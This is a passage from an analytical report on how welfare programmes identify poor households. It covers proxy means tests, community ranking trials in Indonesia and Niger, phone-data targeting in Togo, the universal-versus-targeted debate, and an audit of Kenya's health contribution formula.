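In consumption surveys, poorer households tend to overstate their consumption and richer ones to understate it. Gazeaud (2020), in *A very poor means test?*, used an experiment in Tanzania that randomly assigned eight versions of the consumption questions to more than 4,000 households. He fitted PMTs to the answers from the less reliable versions and compared them with one fitted to the best version. With a poverty line of $1.25 a day, the less reliable data raised targeting errors by 10% to 34%. When he defined the poor as a fixed share of the population, such as the poorest 30%, the effect was small and statistically insignificant, because biased answers, like shrinkage, narrow the range of consumption values much more than they change households' ranking.

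Households that never enter the register are a bigger problem. Indonesia's Unified Database holds over 25 million households, and the government used census-based predictions and local suggestions to choose which households to survey. In *Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty*, Bah, Bazzi and colleagues (2017) matched the database to an independent survey of 5,682 households, all with a child under 16 or an expectant mother. They could then calculate official PMT scores for households outside the database and simulate what would have happened if enumerators had visited everyone.

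For a health insurance programme, visiting everyone would have cut the exclusion error among the poorest tenth from 48% to 34%, with the same number of beneficiaries. For a cash transfer, it would have cut the error from 54% to 41%. Bah and colleagues also tried to improve the ranking by removing registered households with savings, gold, livestock or land that the official survey had not asked about. This reduced exclusion errors by only 2% to 10% of their original level, though it was one simple filter, and a better formula might have achieved more for the households already in the database. They estimate that surveying everyone in the six districts studied would cost about 11% of the extra benefits that the poorest 30% would receive each year.

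PMTs also go out of date. The weights become less accurate as the relationship between proxies and consumption changes, and households' answers become less accurate as their circumstances change. Brown and colleagues tested the effect of outdated weights by taking weights from one survey and applying them to fresh answers one or two years later. With a fixed share of 20%, the error was higher in all five countries than in the main test, though the samples differ slightly. In Nigeria it rose from 39% to 48%. Results were far worse with a fixed poverty line. In Nigeria, the old weights classed so few households as poor that the exclusion error was 96%.

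Real delays are often longer. One widely used family of poverty scorecards was released an average of 3.9 years after the survey. Kidd and colleagues found that 38% of the households a PMT had correctly placed in Uganda's poorest fifth in 2011 had left it by 2013. A programme that kept its original list would still be paying those households and would have no places for others that had fallen into poverty since.

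Ageing can change which method looks best. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that a PMT in Burkina Faso was 14% more accurate than community selection at first, but less accurate later. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock) uses surveys from six countries to study when a PMT needs new weights.

### Machine learning and phone records in Togo

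More flexible methods may improve on ordinary regression, but later work is less hopeful about this than early work. Abt Associates' *Retooling Poverty Targeting Using Out-of-Sample Validation and Machine Learning* (2017) describes an early paper which reported that choosing models by their performance on new data could improve PMTs substantially. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) summarizes several studies as showing that machine learning can predict consumption more accurately, but that the gains in targeting are often modest and vary between settings. Agencies usually treat each estimate as the household's true income. The 2025 paper proves that, under certain conditions, another usable rule never does worse on average than this approach and sometimes does better. It then develops a rule that accounts for how precise each household's estimate is.

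New kinds of data can also be used for targeting, and Togo is the best-known case. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people who had lost work in the Covid-19 lockdown. Togo had no register of poor households, so officials used the voter roll, which listed occupations, to pay informal workers in and around the capital. Later that year the government wanted to reach poor people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts, but had enough money for 29% of them.

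Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the system they built for this. They surveyed thousands of phone users, matched the answers to records of how each person used the phone, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. It works like a PMT with call patterns in place of roofs and toilets. They then compared it with other rules, in the 100 cantons and in a simulated national programme. Every rule selected 29% of people, with the poorest 29% as the target group, so one figure again gives both errors:

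| Rule | 100 poorest cantons | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Informal occupations (original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | not tested | 40% |
| Freshly fitted PMT | not tested | 37% |

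In the rural programme, phone records did better than anything else the government could have used at the time. Nationally, a rule that put farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model, and a newly fitted proxy means test (PMT) did much better than both. Aiken and colleagues present phone data as a supplement for emergencies or for countries without recent records, which seems right. They also warn that a PMT in real use would do worse than the newly fitted one.

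For the rural column, the researchers used a PMT as the standard of true poverty because the phone survey could not measure consumption. That PMT explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption, so errors measured against actual consumption could have been different.

The phone model also lost accuracy quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 10% to 14%, which nearly eliminated the advantage over choosing by area. The formula was one of several obstacles to reaching eligible people. Only about 40% of them tried to register, and 28% of those who tried did not succeed.

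### What a drafted rule inherits

A drafted rule that scores people on roofs, phones and children has the same limited information as a PMT. Among all point systems that add up the same proxies, least squares finds the one whose scores correlate best with log consumption in the survey. A language model that assigns the points by judgement can equal that correlation on the same survey but cannot beat it. The drafted rule could still make fewer mistakes at some cut-offs, because the highest correlation does not guarantee the fewest errors among the poorest 20%. It could also do better than an outdated PMT on new or much later data. But without an advantage such as better proxies, there is little reason to expect a drafted rule of this kind to miss far fewer than half of the poorest 20%.

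The Togo comparison gives some indication of how much worse unfitted weights might be. The researchers built the asset index without using consumption data, giving the most weight to the assets that best captured differences in what households owned. Nationally, its error was 46%, nine points higher than the PMT's, although the PMT also drew on different facts. In the rural sample, where a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle dominated the index, it did no better than a lottery. Kidd and colleagues likewise found higher errors in two PMTs, in Kenya and Zambia, whose designers had not used consumption data.

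Togo's original rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest people, but officials had written it to help workers hit by the lockdown, and informal workers around the capital were a sensible choice for that purpose. A drafter told only to help "the most vulnerable" could write a rule for either group. The occupation rule that did well used the same column of the voter roll, but the researchers had used survey data to find out which workers were poorest.

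Other errors carry over unchanged. Households missing from the register stay missing, answers become outdated, and how a rule treats blank answers can decide who gets a grant. Small choices about weights or proxies will probably also change whether many households qualify while the total error stays about the same, so two drafted rules with equal back-test scores could select quite different households.

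The 81% exclusion error does not carry over to the council, because it came from comparing shrunken predictions of consumption with a poverty line. A drafted rule that gives points and fills 200 places does not predict consumption. When the rule is tested on a survey, overfitting will not inflate its results unless the model saw that survey while writing the rule. If the council gives the model the survey and asks it to run a regression, the result is a PMT. Biased consumption answers cannot distort weights that were not fitted to them, but they can still distort a back-test. Such weights have no survey date but can still be out of date, since the link between lacking a phone and being poor changes once nearly all of a household's neighbours own one.

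All these percentages are also based on the assumption that need means low consumption. Bah and colleagues recall an ascetic in the Indian village of Palanpur who owned many assets and chose to spend very little. A consumption survey would count him as poor, although his neighbours knew he wasn't.

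## Field trials and interviews on what people mean by need

The ascetic of Palanpur is a single case, but a whole village might consistently name different households from those a consumption survey identifies. A rule that departs from the survey may then be a correct interpretation of "the neediest". A large trial in Indonesia tested this by letting some neighbourhoods choose the recipients themselves.

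### A trial in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods

Indonesia's government had reason to worry about how people judged its lists. Amid protests over who received its national cash payments, more than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in the programme. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the national statistics bureau to compare three ways of choosing who would get a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. The trial took place in 640 neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each, across three provinces. The organisers fixed the number of recipients in advance, at about 30% of households overall, and assigned a method to each neighbourhood at random:

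- **PMT (209 neighbourhoods).** Enumerators visited every household, recorded 49 facts and calculated a score, using weights fitted separately for each district.
- **Community selection (214).** Residents ranked all the households at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best-off, and drew name cards in random order. Residents decided where each card belonged by comparing the household with those already on the string. Nobody at the meeting knew how many households would be paid.
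- **Hybrid (217).** Residents held the same meeting, but enumerators then visited the households at the poor end, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and a PMT made the final choice.

A survey firm had already measured consumption in 5,756 of the households. Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

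| | PMT | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly classified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out (exclusion error) | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Non-poor households selected | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Richest third of households selected | 13% | 16% | 15% |

The last two rows use non-poor households as the denominator. Inclusion errors make up roughly 41% of recipients under the PMT and 47% under community selection.

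By the government's definition, the PMT did slightly better. The three-point gap in the top row is only weakly significant, and much of it came from households near the poverty line. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme paying about $10 a month. It would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the PMT and to 32.0% with either alternative. That half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

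Acceptance varied far more. About 57% of neighbourhood heads thought the PMT an appropriate method, compared with 94% for community selection. Complaint boxes received an average of 1.7 complaints in PMT neighbourhoods and 0.6 in those where residents had chosen the recipients. Neighbourhood heads were more satisfied with the hybrid than with the PMT, but ordinary residents were not. Since the hybrid also made more errors than the PMT, Alatas and colleagues saw no reason to use it.

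In half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only a few local leaders could attend. Satisfaction there was just as high as in the other half, so enjoyment of being consulted does not explain it. Residents may have valued knowing that the decision was local, or they may have thought the list itself was better. The trial could not fully separate these two explanations.

### What the neighbours were judging

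Residents may have made more errors because they did not know who consumed little, or because they meant something else by "poor". In the survey before the trial, people had ranked some of their neighbours privately and placed their own household on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. Alatas and colleagues correlated these answers with the ranking each method produced, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

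| Ranking compared with | PMT | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Community selection agreed with what neighbours thought in private, which is unsurprising since neighbours made the selection together. It also came closer to how households saw their own position (bottom row), which is more telling.

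Ignorance does not seem to explain much of the gap between neighbours' rankings and consumption. Among households with equal PMT scores, neighbours tended to rank those that consumed less as poorer, so they knew things that the 49 facts did not cover. Their rankings also differed from consumption in consistent ways. At the same consumption per person, people at the meetings ranked widows' households about 11 percentile points poorer than others, and households of local leaders and their relatives about five points richer. They ranked larger households as better off, perhaps because people who live together share costs. In the private rankings, but not at the meetings, neighbours also ranked households with a disabled or seriously ill member as poorer. Families that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol were also ranked as slightly poorer, so neighbours do not appear to have been punishing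 bad habits.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents judged a household's ability to earn and to survive bad luck, as well as its current spending. This is the most natural reading, although the researchers cannot rule out that residents lacked some information. Residents also ranked households with poorly educated heads as poorer, perhaps only because schooling is easier to observe than consumption.

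The standard seems to have been widely shared within each neighbourhood. Afternoon meetings drew more women than evening ones, but their results were barely different. Fifty-four households who know one another may well come close to agreeing on who is neediest.

### When the selectors favour themselves

Under local selection, leaders may steer money to their relatives. The Indonesian trial tested for this with leaders-only meetings, for which the neighbourhood head chose at most seven participants. Error rates were about the same as at open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to receive money under community selection than under the PMT, though this gap seems to have been smaller with leaders-only meetings. Fatigue may have been a bigger problem. Meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and the last household considered was an estimated 5.6 percentage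 points more likely to be wrongly classified than the first, although that estimate is imprecise.

A single payment of $3 gives people little reason to cheat, but Niger's national programme paid selected households about $17 a month for two years. Premand and Schnitzer (2021), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned 318 villages there to a PMT, to community selection or to a formula for predicting food insecurity. Under community selection, each village formed three committees of five people, and the programme averaged their rankings. Committee members' households were still 12 percentage points more likely to be selected than other households with similar measured welfare. Nearly half of the people surveyed believed that members tried to benefit themselves.

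The committees also did poorly at finding households with low consumption. Of the households they chose, 85% were below the poverty line, the same share as among those they passed over. Of those the PMT chose, 93% were. The committees did pick households with fewer possessions, fewer animals and lower incomes, so their choices were not random. But the PMT's choices matched local opinion about as well as theirs did. Other villagers considered 59% of its recipients very poor, compared with 62% of the committees'. The formula and local opinion differed much less in Niger than in Indonesia.

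Community selection was also no better accepted than the PMT. Among households that received nothing, those in PMT villages were nine percentage points more likely than those in community-selection villages to want the same method used again, even though they were also 16 points more likely to say that a household that was not poor had been included. About 99% of recipients were very satisfied with the process, compared with 65% of non-recipients, so an agency that surveys only recipients will learn little about whether people accept its rule.

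The difference between the two countries might be due to larger payments or to the use of committees instead of open meetings. It might also arise because nearly all of Niger's villagers were poor, which makes them harder to rank. Neither trial randomly varied any of these factors. Premand and Schnitzer did find that community selection produced more inclusion errors in villages with little inequality. They also found that each committee tended to miss poor households that few villagers knew, and that averaging the three rankings corrected this.

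The objection about bias is sound, but it applies to only some of the cases where judgments of need differ from measured consumption. Residents who think a widow is worse off than her spending suggests can give a reason that others might accept, whereas nobody would defend giving people extra points for sitting on the committee. An error rate based on consumption counts both as the same kind of mistake.

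Evidence from Burkina Faso also favours formulas when the aim is to find households with low consumption. *Community-Based versus Statistical Targeting of Anti-Poverty Programs*, by Hillebrecht, Klonner and colleagues, compared the results of real community exercises with four statistical methods and found community selection substantially less accurate in villages. The comparison was not randomised, and the same research group reported elsewhere that community selection had an advantage in later years, which makes the case for formulas less clear.

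The choice of method also matters less than the budget in places as poor as rural Niger. In a 2018 version of their study, Premand and Schnitzer describe the differences between methods as small compared with the exclusion caused by limited funding. The programme aimed to cover 40% of households in villages where about 85% were poor, so even a perfect list would have left out more than half of the poor.

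### Are the poorest also the ones who gain most?

Villagers and statisticians in these trials disagreed about who was worst off, but both assumed that the worst-off households should come before those a grant would help most. These are not always the same households, so a drafter needs to know which ones officials mean by "need".

Haushofer and colleagues examined this with data from a randomised trial in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to eligible households. The trial covered 653 villages, and the analysis used survey data from almost 5,000 households. They used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method, to predict from easily observed characteristics how deprived a household would be without the payment and how much the payment would improve its consumption, food security, income and assets. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues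 had registered the question and the outcomes in advance in *GE Effects of Cash Transfers* (2017). This limits the scope for picking convenient results afterwards.

The two aims conflicted. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households only by deprivation was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare, unless the policymaker had extremely redistributive preferences. Suppose a payment would raise the consumption of a very poor household by $200 and that of a somewhat less poor household by $300. A policymaker would choose to pay the poorer household only if they considered a dollar more than one and a half times as valuable to it as to the other. In the Kenyan data, policymakers would have to give the poorest households' gains very high extra weight for deprivation alone to be the best guide.

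The poorest do not necessarily gain least everywhere. In Niger, where Premand and Schnitzer could compare the programme's effects across methods, the payments tended to help households chosen by the PMT, which were poorer, more than those chosen by committees. Most of the trials that Sharma and Wilder studied had results in the same direction. The Kenyan conclusion may also depend on the statistical method. In an earlier version of their paper, Haushofer and colleagues warned that a planner who used simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion.

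### Officials and practitioners on need

A trial reveals rival definitions of need only if its designers thought to measure them. Interviews can uncover others, but they cannot show how common each definition is or how often using it would change who gets help.

Kenya's attempt to pay health insurance premiums for a million poor households illustrates both points. For *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026), Maritim, Mbau and colleagues interviewed 23 people, including national and county officials, staff of the insurance fund, donors and community health volunteers, then discussed the findings at a workshop with 57 participants. The plan had been to identify poor households with a national PMT. Counties insisted on choosing the households themselves, and the government gave each county a quota. Some counties used community rankings and others used their own versions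 of a PMT. One interviewee said, "I could qualify as an indigent in Nyeri, but not in Uasin Gishu."

The title's claim comes from a county official, who said, "Poverty at the local level is social, it is not mathematical." Other participants objected on more practical grounds to the PMT planned for a successor scheme. They said that the poorest people often have no phone and cannot afford to miss a day's work for an assessment, and that applicants would soon learn which answers lowered their premiums. But an official from the insurance fund defended the formula because the counties' methods had been subjective and inconsistent.

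Not all of this inconsistency reflects different ideas of poverty. In the second phase, counties had 24 hours to submit their lists, just before Christmas, and many simply collected names. Staff in one county registered people in markets instead of visiting their homes, and politicians wanted credit for the benefits. Maritim and colleagues did not interview poor households as a group, so the study mainly records what officials and organisations think poverty means locally.

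A precise definition may not remove the need for local judgement. Ghana's health insurance rules defined an indigent person as someone with no job, no income, no fixed home and no support from anyone. In *Ghana’s Journey towards Universal Health Coverage*, an official asks how anyone could track informal earnings, where people sleep and what their relatives give them. His scheme relied on community leaders' judgement instead of the legal test to identify the very poor.

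In Los Angeles, the difficulty was deciding what the matching system should achieve. For *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers who influence how the city matches homeless people to housing. The city had long ranked people by a vulnerability score from 0 to 17, but White clients tended to score higher than others, and the creators of the questionnaire behind the score had never intended it for matching. The score now helps determine who is eligible for housing instead of ranking them.

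The interviewer showed participants two versions of an algorithm that assigns people to queues for different kinds of help. One gave racial groups equal rates of access to supportive housing, and the other gave them equal rates of leaving homelessness. A rule is very unlikely to achieve both. A city committee had already found that Black clients received supportive housing at least as often as other groups but returned to homelessness much more often. Equal access would therefore meet the first standard but fall short of the second.

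The policymakers welcomed the idea of an AI tool that worked alongside human decision-makers, but they disagreed about its design. Their openness is weak evidence of wider support, since the researchers recruited all 13 through one contact at the housing authority and showed them the potential benefits of a particular system. The disagreement is more informative, because even a small group of specialists in one city did not agree on a single goal.

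*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports work with practitioners at a large Canadian child welfare agency, some of whom co-wrote the paper. They used a language model to check whether caseworkers' notes showed progress towards the goals in a family's service plan. The model could help to flag progress and gaps, but it missed developments that took a social worker's trained judgement to recognise, where practitioners would most have wanted help. For example, one goal was for a child to grow up with parents who handle conflict in a healthy way, which no form field records. The study did not rank people for services or survey staff opinion, so it shows a limit of case records more than a view held by caseworkers in general.

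### How far the definitions diverge

People who define need differently would still reject many of the same lists of recipients. In Indonesia, all three methods excluded at least five-sixths of the richest third of households. A drafted rule that gave many of its grants to that group would fail by both the survey's standard and the neighbours'. The methods differed mostly over households near the cut-off, where changing the definition of need can easily change who is selected.

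Suppose the residents of the council's district rank widows as people at the Indonesian meetings did. On a register of 1,000 households, 11 percentile points are 110 places. A widow whose household has the 300th-lowest consumption would move up to 190th and receive one of the 200 grants, and a household that consumes less than hers could lose its grant. Ranking by consumption alone and ranking widows higher are both reasonable readings of "the most vulnerable families", and a language model cannot determine from those words alone which one the councillors wanted.

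## Records of targeting schemes in use

A back-test shows how well a rule ranks households that a survey team has already found and questioned. Schemes in use are also affected by outdated registers, applicants who give up, and eligible people who never hear of the benefit. Many national surveys record which benefits households receive, so researchers can compare a scheme's actual recipients with the people it was meant to reach.

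*Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) reports the share of intended recipients missed by 42 schemes and registers of poor people in 25 low- and middle-income countries. Schemes aimed at the poorest missed between 44% and 97%. Bolivia's universal pension missed about 8%, and Mongolia's universal child benefit about 2%. The research came from Development Pathways, a consultancy that favours universal programmes. In *Revealed* (2019), which announced an earlier version covering 38 schemes, the consultancy urged governments to support universal programmes instead of targeted ones.

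### How the surveys measured the errors

For each scheme, Kidd and Athias took the category it serves, such as families with children or people above pension age, and ranked the members of that category from poorest to richest. They set the number of intended recipients equal to the number of people the scheme reached, starting with the poorest. If a family benefit reached 10% of families, the poorest 10% were its intended recipients, and the exclusion error was the share of them who did not receive it. Because the intended and actual recipients were equal in number, the inclusion error was the same as the exclusion error. For a universal scheme, everyone in the category was an intended recipient.

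| Scheme | How it chooses recipients | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | Declared income, with a quota for each municipality | 44% |
| Peru, Juntos | PMT | 46% |
| Vietnam, national list of the poor | Community selection | 49% |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | Community selection and PMT | 70% |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support Programme | PMT | 73% |
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | PMT | 82% |
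| Rwanda, Vision Umurenge (direct support) | Community selection | 90% |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | PMT | 96% |
| Bolivia, Renta Dignidad | Universal pension | 8% |
| Mongolia, Child Money Programme | Universal child benefit | 2% |

Of the 29 schemes and registers aimed at the poorest quarter or less of their category, six missed fewer than half of their target group and five missed more than 90%. The median scheme missed 61%. The best result came from Brazil, where people declared their own incomes and nobody checked them. Kidd and Athias attribute much of this result to municipal quotas, which sent more places to poorer areas, so it is weak evidence of how honestly people declared.

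The errors are hard to compare without knowing what share of people each scheme covered, since even a lottery misses fewer of its target group when it has more places. Kidd and Athias report a correlation of −0.80 between coverage and exclusion error and conclude that wide coverage makes targeting more effective. But if every scheme had chosen recipients at random, the correlation would have been about −1. South Africa's child grant reaches 71% of children and misses 13% of its target group, while a lottery with the same coverage would miss 29%.

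Comparing these figures with tests on paper gives a rough idea of how much error is added after the formula is finished. Indonesia's Program Keluarga Harapan targets about the poorest 7% to 10% of households, and its error in practice was 82%. The formulas that Kidd and Wylde tested on paper had errors of 57% to 75% at coverage of 5% to 10%. The populations differ, since the Indonesian scheme serves only certain families, but much of its error seems to have been present in the formula before anyone visited a household.

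The surveys themselves add some error. *Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the World Bank's book on targeting, warns that general surveys may include few recipients of a small programme, and that the survey questions may fail to identify those recipients. An analyst may also rank households by a measure of welfare that differs from the programme's. The payment can also distort the ranking, because it makes recipients look better off than they were when the scheme chose them.

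Time also distorts the measured error rate. Kidd and Athias found that only 48% of the Indonesian households in the poorest fifth in 2010 had been in it in 2009. A scheme that picked the poorest fifth perfectly in 2009 would appear to miss about half of the poorest fifth in 2010. Some of that movement is probably noise in the surveys, but a family that lost its income after the last registration round still goes without help.

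### The same money for fewer people or for everyone

*Measurement and Interpretation*, by World Bank authors, replies that exclusion is unavoidable when money is short. It reports that 34% of Ethiopians were poor but social assistance covered only 8% of the population. In Tanzania the figures were 47% and 13%. Even if every recipient had been poor, the Ethiopian programmes would have left out 76% of poor people and the Tanzanian ones 72%. Madagascar had more than 20 poor people for every person served.

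This is a good reply to anyone who measures errors against a poverty line. It does not explain the range of 44% to 97%, because Kidd and Athias had already limited each target group to the number of places. Under their method, a perfect ranking would have had zero error in Ethiopia as well.

The World Bank's stronger argument concerns how much a universal benefit would pay. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance: A New Look at Old Dilemmas* (2022) holds that, for a given budget, putting poorer households first can do more to reduce poverty. In its ten-person example, the government has $30 and the poverty line is $20. The four poor people have incomes of $6, $8, $11 and $15, so they need $40 between them to reach the line. By the book's calculation, paying the second- and third-poorest people would close 53% of this gap, while paying everyone would close 30%. The other rows below follow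 from the same sums.

| Who receives the $30 | Payment each | Share of the two poorest left out | Poverty gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two poorest | $15 | 0% | 65% |
| The second and third poorest | $15 | 50% | 53% |
| The third and fourth poorest | $15 | 100% | 35% |
| Two people drawn by lot | $15 | 80% on average | 20% on average |
| All ten people | $3 | 0% | 30% |

A rule that misses both of the poorest people (the third row) still closes slightly more of the gap than the universal payment, but it gives nothing to the person on $6, who would get $3 under the universal payment. Someone who cares most about that person should prefer the universal payment, even though it leaves a larger total gap. The lottery does worse than paying everyone because most of its money goes to people above the line.

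A larger budget for the universal scheme could change the result. With $53, or $5.33 per person, it would close as much of the gap as paying $15 to the second- and third-poorest people. With $70, it would match the perfect ranking. So the dispute depends heavily on whether voters would pay more for a benefit they also receive.

Gelbach and Pritchett built a model in which a policymaker who understands that the budget depends on public support spends all of it on the universal payment, and the poor end up better off than under any targeted alternative. Development Pathways similarly argues that universal schemes are more popular and often pay more per person, and gives an example that costs 5% of GDP. However, popularity did not protect Mongolia's child benefit. Kidd and Athias report that in 2017 the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Asian Development Bank made the government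 restrict it to 80% of children by threatening to withdraw loans.

Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, tested the fixed-budget argument on national surveys from Indonesia and Peru. They fitted a PMT to half of the households in each survey and used it to choose recipients in the other half. They varied the cut-off while holding the total budget constant, so that each household received less as more households qualified. To compare the outcomes, they gave every household the welfare score

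(income per person + benefit per person)^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

and added up the scores. With ρ set at 3, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to one person as to another who has twice as much. The best scheme paid about 19% of the population in Indonesia and 18% in Peru, and the conclusion was similar with ρ at 1 or 5.

Those best schemes had exclusion errors of 58% and 52%. Part of this exclusion came from a deliberate choice to serve fewer people. Hanna and Olken's Indonesian target group was about 33% of the sample, so a scheme that serves 19% of the sample must leave out at least 42% of the target group. By their measure, paying fewer people more was still better. Abolishing the targeting surveys would have saved only 0.8% of the annual transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru.

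Hanna and Olken also recognise costs that the welfare score omits. At middling cut-offs, households with nearly equal incomes got different decisions about 30% of the time in Indonesia and 20% in Peru. This gives some support to Kidd's complaint, reported by iAfrica, that such a system "feels like a lottery", although a PMT finds the poor much better than a lottery does.

A larger universal budget would also require more tax revenue. About 87.5% of employed people in Indonesia and 79% in Peru earn too little to pay income tax, so the money would have to come from the small group who do pay it or from taxes on consumption, which the poor also pay.

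### Kenya's health contributions

Kenya uses a PMT to set health insurance contributions for households without a salary. Its Social Health Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024 as part of President William Ruto's promise of health care for all, and everyone must register. As allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) explains, employers deduct 2.75% of each salary. Around 83% of workers, however, are in the informal economy and have no payslip. Households without a salary pay 2.75% of the income that the authority estimates for them. Everyone pays at least 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month.

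The estimate comes from an ordinary linear regression fitted to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. The regression predicts the logarithm of consumption per person from 43 facts, including the material of the roof and walls, the type of toilet, the source of drinking water, whether the household owns a radio or a bicycle, and the sex of its head. The weights differ between urban and rural households. Officials call the system AI, but iAfrica notes that it does not use a language model.

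The Kenyan authority bases its bills directly on the prediction, so shrinkage towards the mean raises what the poorest pay and lowers what the richest pay.

#### Warnings before the launch

The government published the formula in March 2024 but described its inputs only as "household-specific and individual-specific indicators". In Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), a source said that the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had both warned that the system would struggle with irregular earnings. A former UN employee confirmed that the organisation had advised against using it in its current form, and another insider said the project was "bulldozed through".

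IDinsight, a consultancy the authority had hired to evaluate the system, objected in writing that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too many middle-income households and too few from the poorest areas, and several economic shocks had hit the country since the interviews. IDinsight had no newer national data, so it proposed adjustments and a way for people to contest their bills. Its final report, delivered days before the launch, estimated a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households but did not guarantee that the model as a whole would improve.

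David Khaoya, a health economist who advised the ministry during the early design, said the government knew it was making a trade-off. It could assess poor households correctly and undercharge many rich ones, or assess the rich correctly and overcharge more of the poor. It chose to assess the rich correctly. Khaoya defended this choice because a rich person who gets a low bill will "never own up", whereas a poor person who gets a high one can appeal.

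This choice implies a cost ratio that treats overcharging a poor household as the less serious mistake, on the grounds that appeals can correct it. That makes sense only if appeals work, and a household that does not know which answers raised its bill will find it hard to show that the bill is wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a Nairobi woman, Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant and appealed through the automated line. The authority refused without giving a reason, though one case cannot show how often appeals fail. An engineer who worked on the model recalled officials asking whether it could produce "a higher yield", which suggests another possible motive for the choice.

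#### The audit

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and *The Guardian* published their investigation in May 2026. The authority had at first ignored their request for the formula, variables and weights. It disclosed the formula and variables in November 2025, only after an order from the ombudsman, but kept the weights secret. The reporters obtained the 2021 survey and estimated the weights themselves.

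Lighthouse Reports describes the method. The team fitted separate urban and rural regressions to 80% of the households, predicted the consumption of the remaining 20%, and compared the predictions with what those households had actually consumed. The R-squared was 0.66 in urban areas and 0.46 in rural ones, which is typical of a PMT. The main results were:

- The model overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and was correct for 16%.
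- It underestimated the consumption of more than 60% of the richest households.
- It placed 39% of the poorest two-fifths above that group, and more than half of the poorest quarter above theirs.

The model more often misclassified poor families, to their disadvantage, if they had electricity, lived in a richer county or had a head who had finished secondary school, all of which usually go with money. One elderly farming couple in the survey, from Murang'a, sometimes skipped meals. The model raised its estimate for them partly because their household had a radio, a covered toilet and a member with a year of vocational training. Their contribution would have been over two and a half times too high.

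The team also tested IDinsight's adjustments, which first sorted households into broad income groups and then into narrower bands. The original regression put 54% of low-income households in the correct band, and the adjusted version put 47% there. IDinsight had tested its changes on its own newer survey, so its estimate of an improvement could still be right for households in 2024.

Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction, but its weights may differ from the real ones, since the authority could have cleaned its data or corrected the predictions afterwards. Real applicants also fill in their own forms, and some may not report everything they own, such as a radio. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the pattern is much less so, because shrinkage would produce it in almost any regression of this kind. The audit did not test whether another method would have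 done better.

Work on the design had reported smaller errors. *Social protection in Kenya*, a working paper on a PMT for subsidising health insurance, gave an exclusion error of 25.9% for the poorest 40%, compared with the audit's 39%. For the poorest quarter it gave 2.7%, which is far below other PMT results, so the figure may be based on a different base population or a more generous cut-off.

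#### The authority's defence

The authority replied that the old fund had been less fair. As Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, it said that informal workers used to pay up to 5% of their income while some high earners paid 0.17%. It called proxy means testing a "globally recognised best practice". It also pointed to full subsidies for the very poorest, payment by instalments, and an appeals process that it promised to make simpler and faster.

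Its main evidence was that the authority had assessed 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less, and only 0.4% at more than 3,500. These figures show that most bills are low by the scheme's own standards, but not that they match what households earn. A family that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 800 is counted in the 92%. Shrinkage would also keep high bills rare.

The comparison with the old fund is stronger, but it depends on accurate predictions. Informal workers who joined the old fund paid a flat 500 shillings, or 5% of a monthly income of 10,000. If the new system assesses a household with that income correctly, the household pays the minimum of 300 shillings, or 3%. But a community health worker in a poor part of Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers are billed 650 shillings. At that rate the same household pays 6.5%, more than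 under the old fund, and joining is no longer optional.

The policy remains in dispute. In July 2026 Ruto announced plans to drop means-tested funding for university students. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator urged him to do the same with the health scheme.

### Enrolment, old data and take-up

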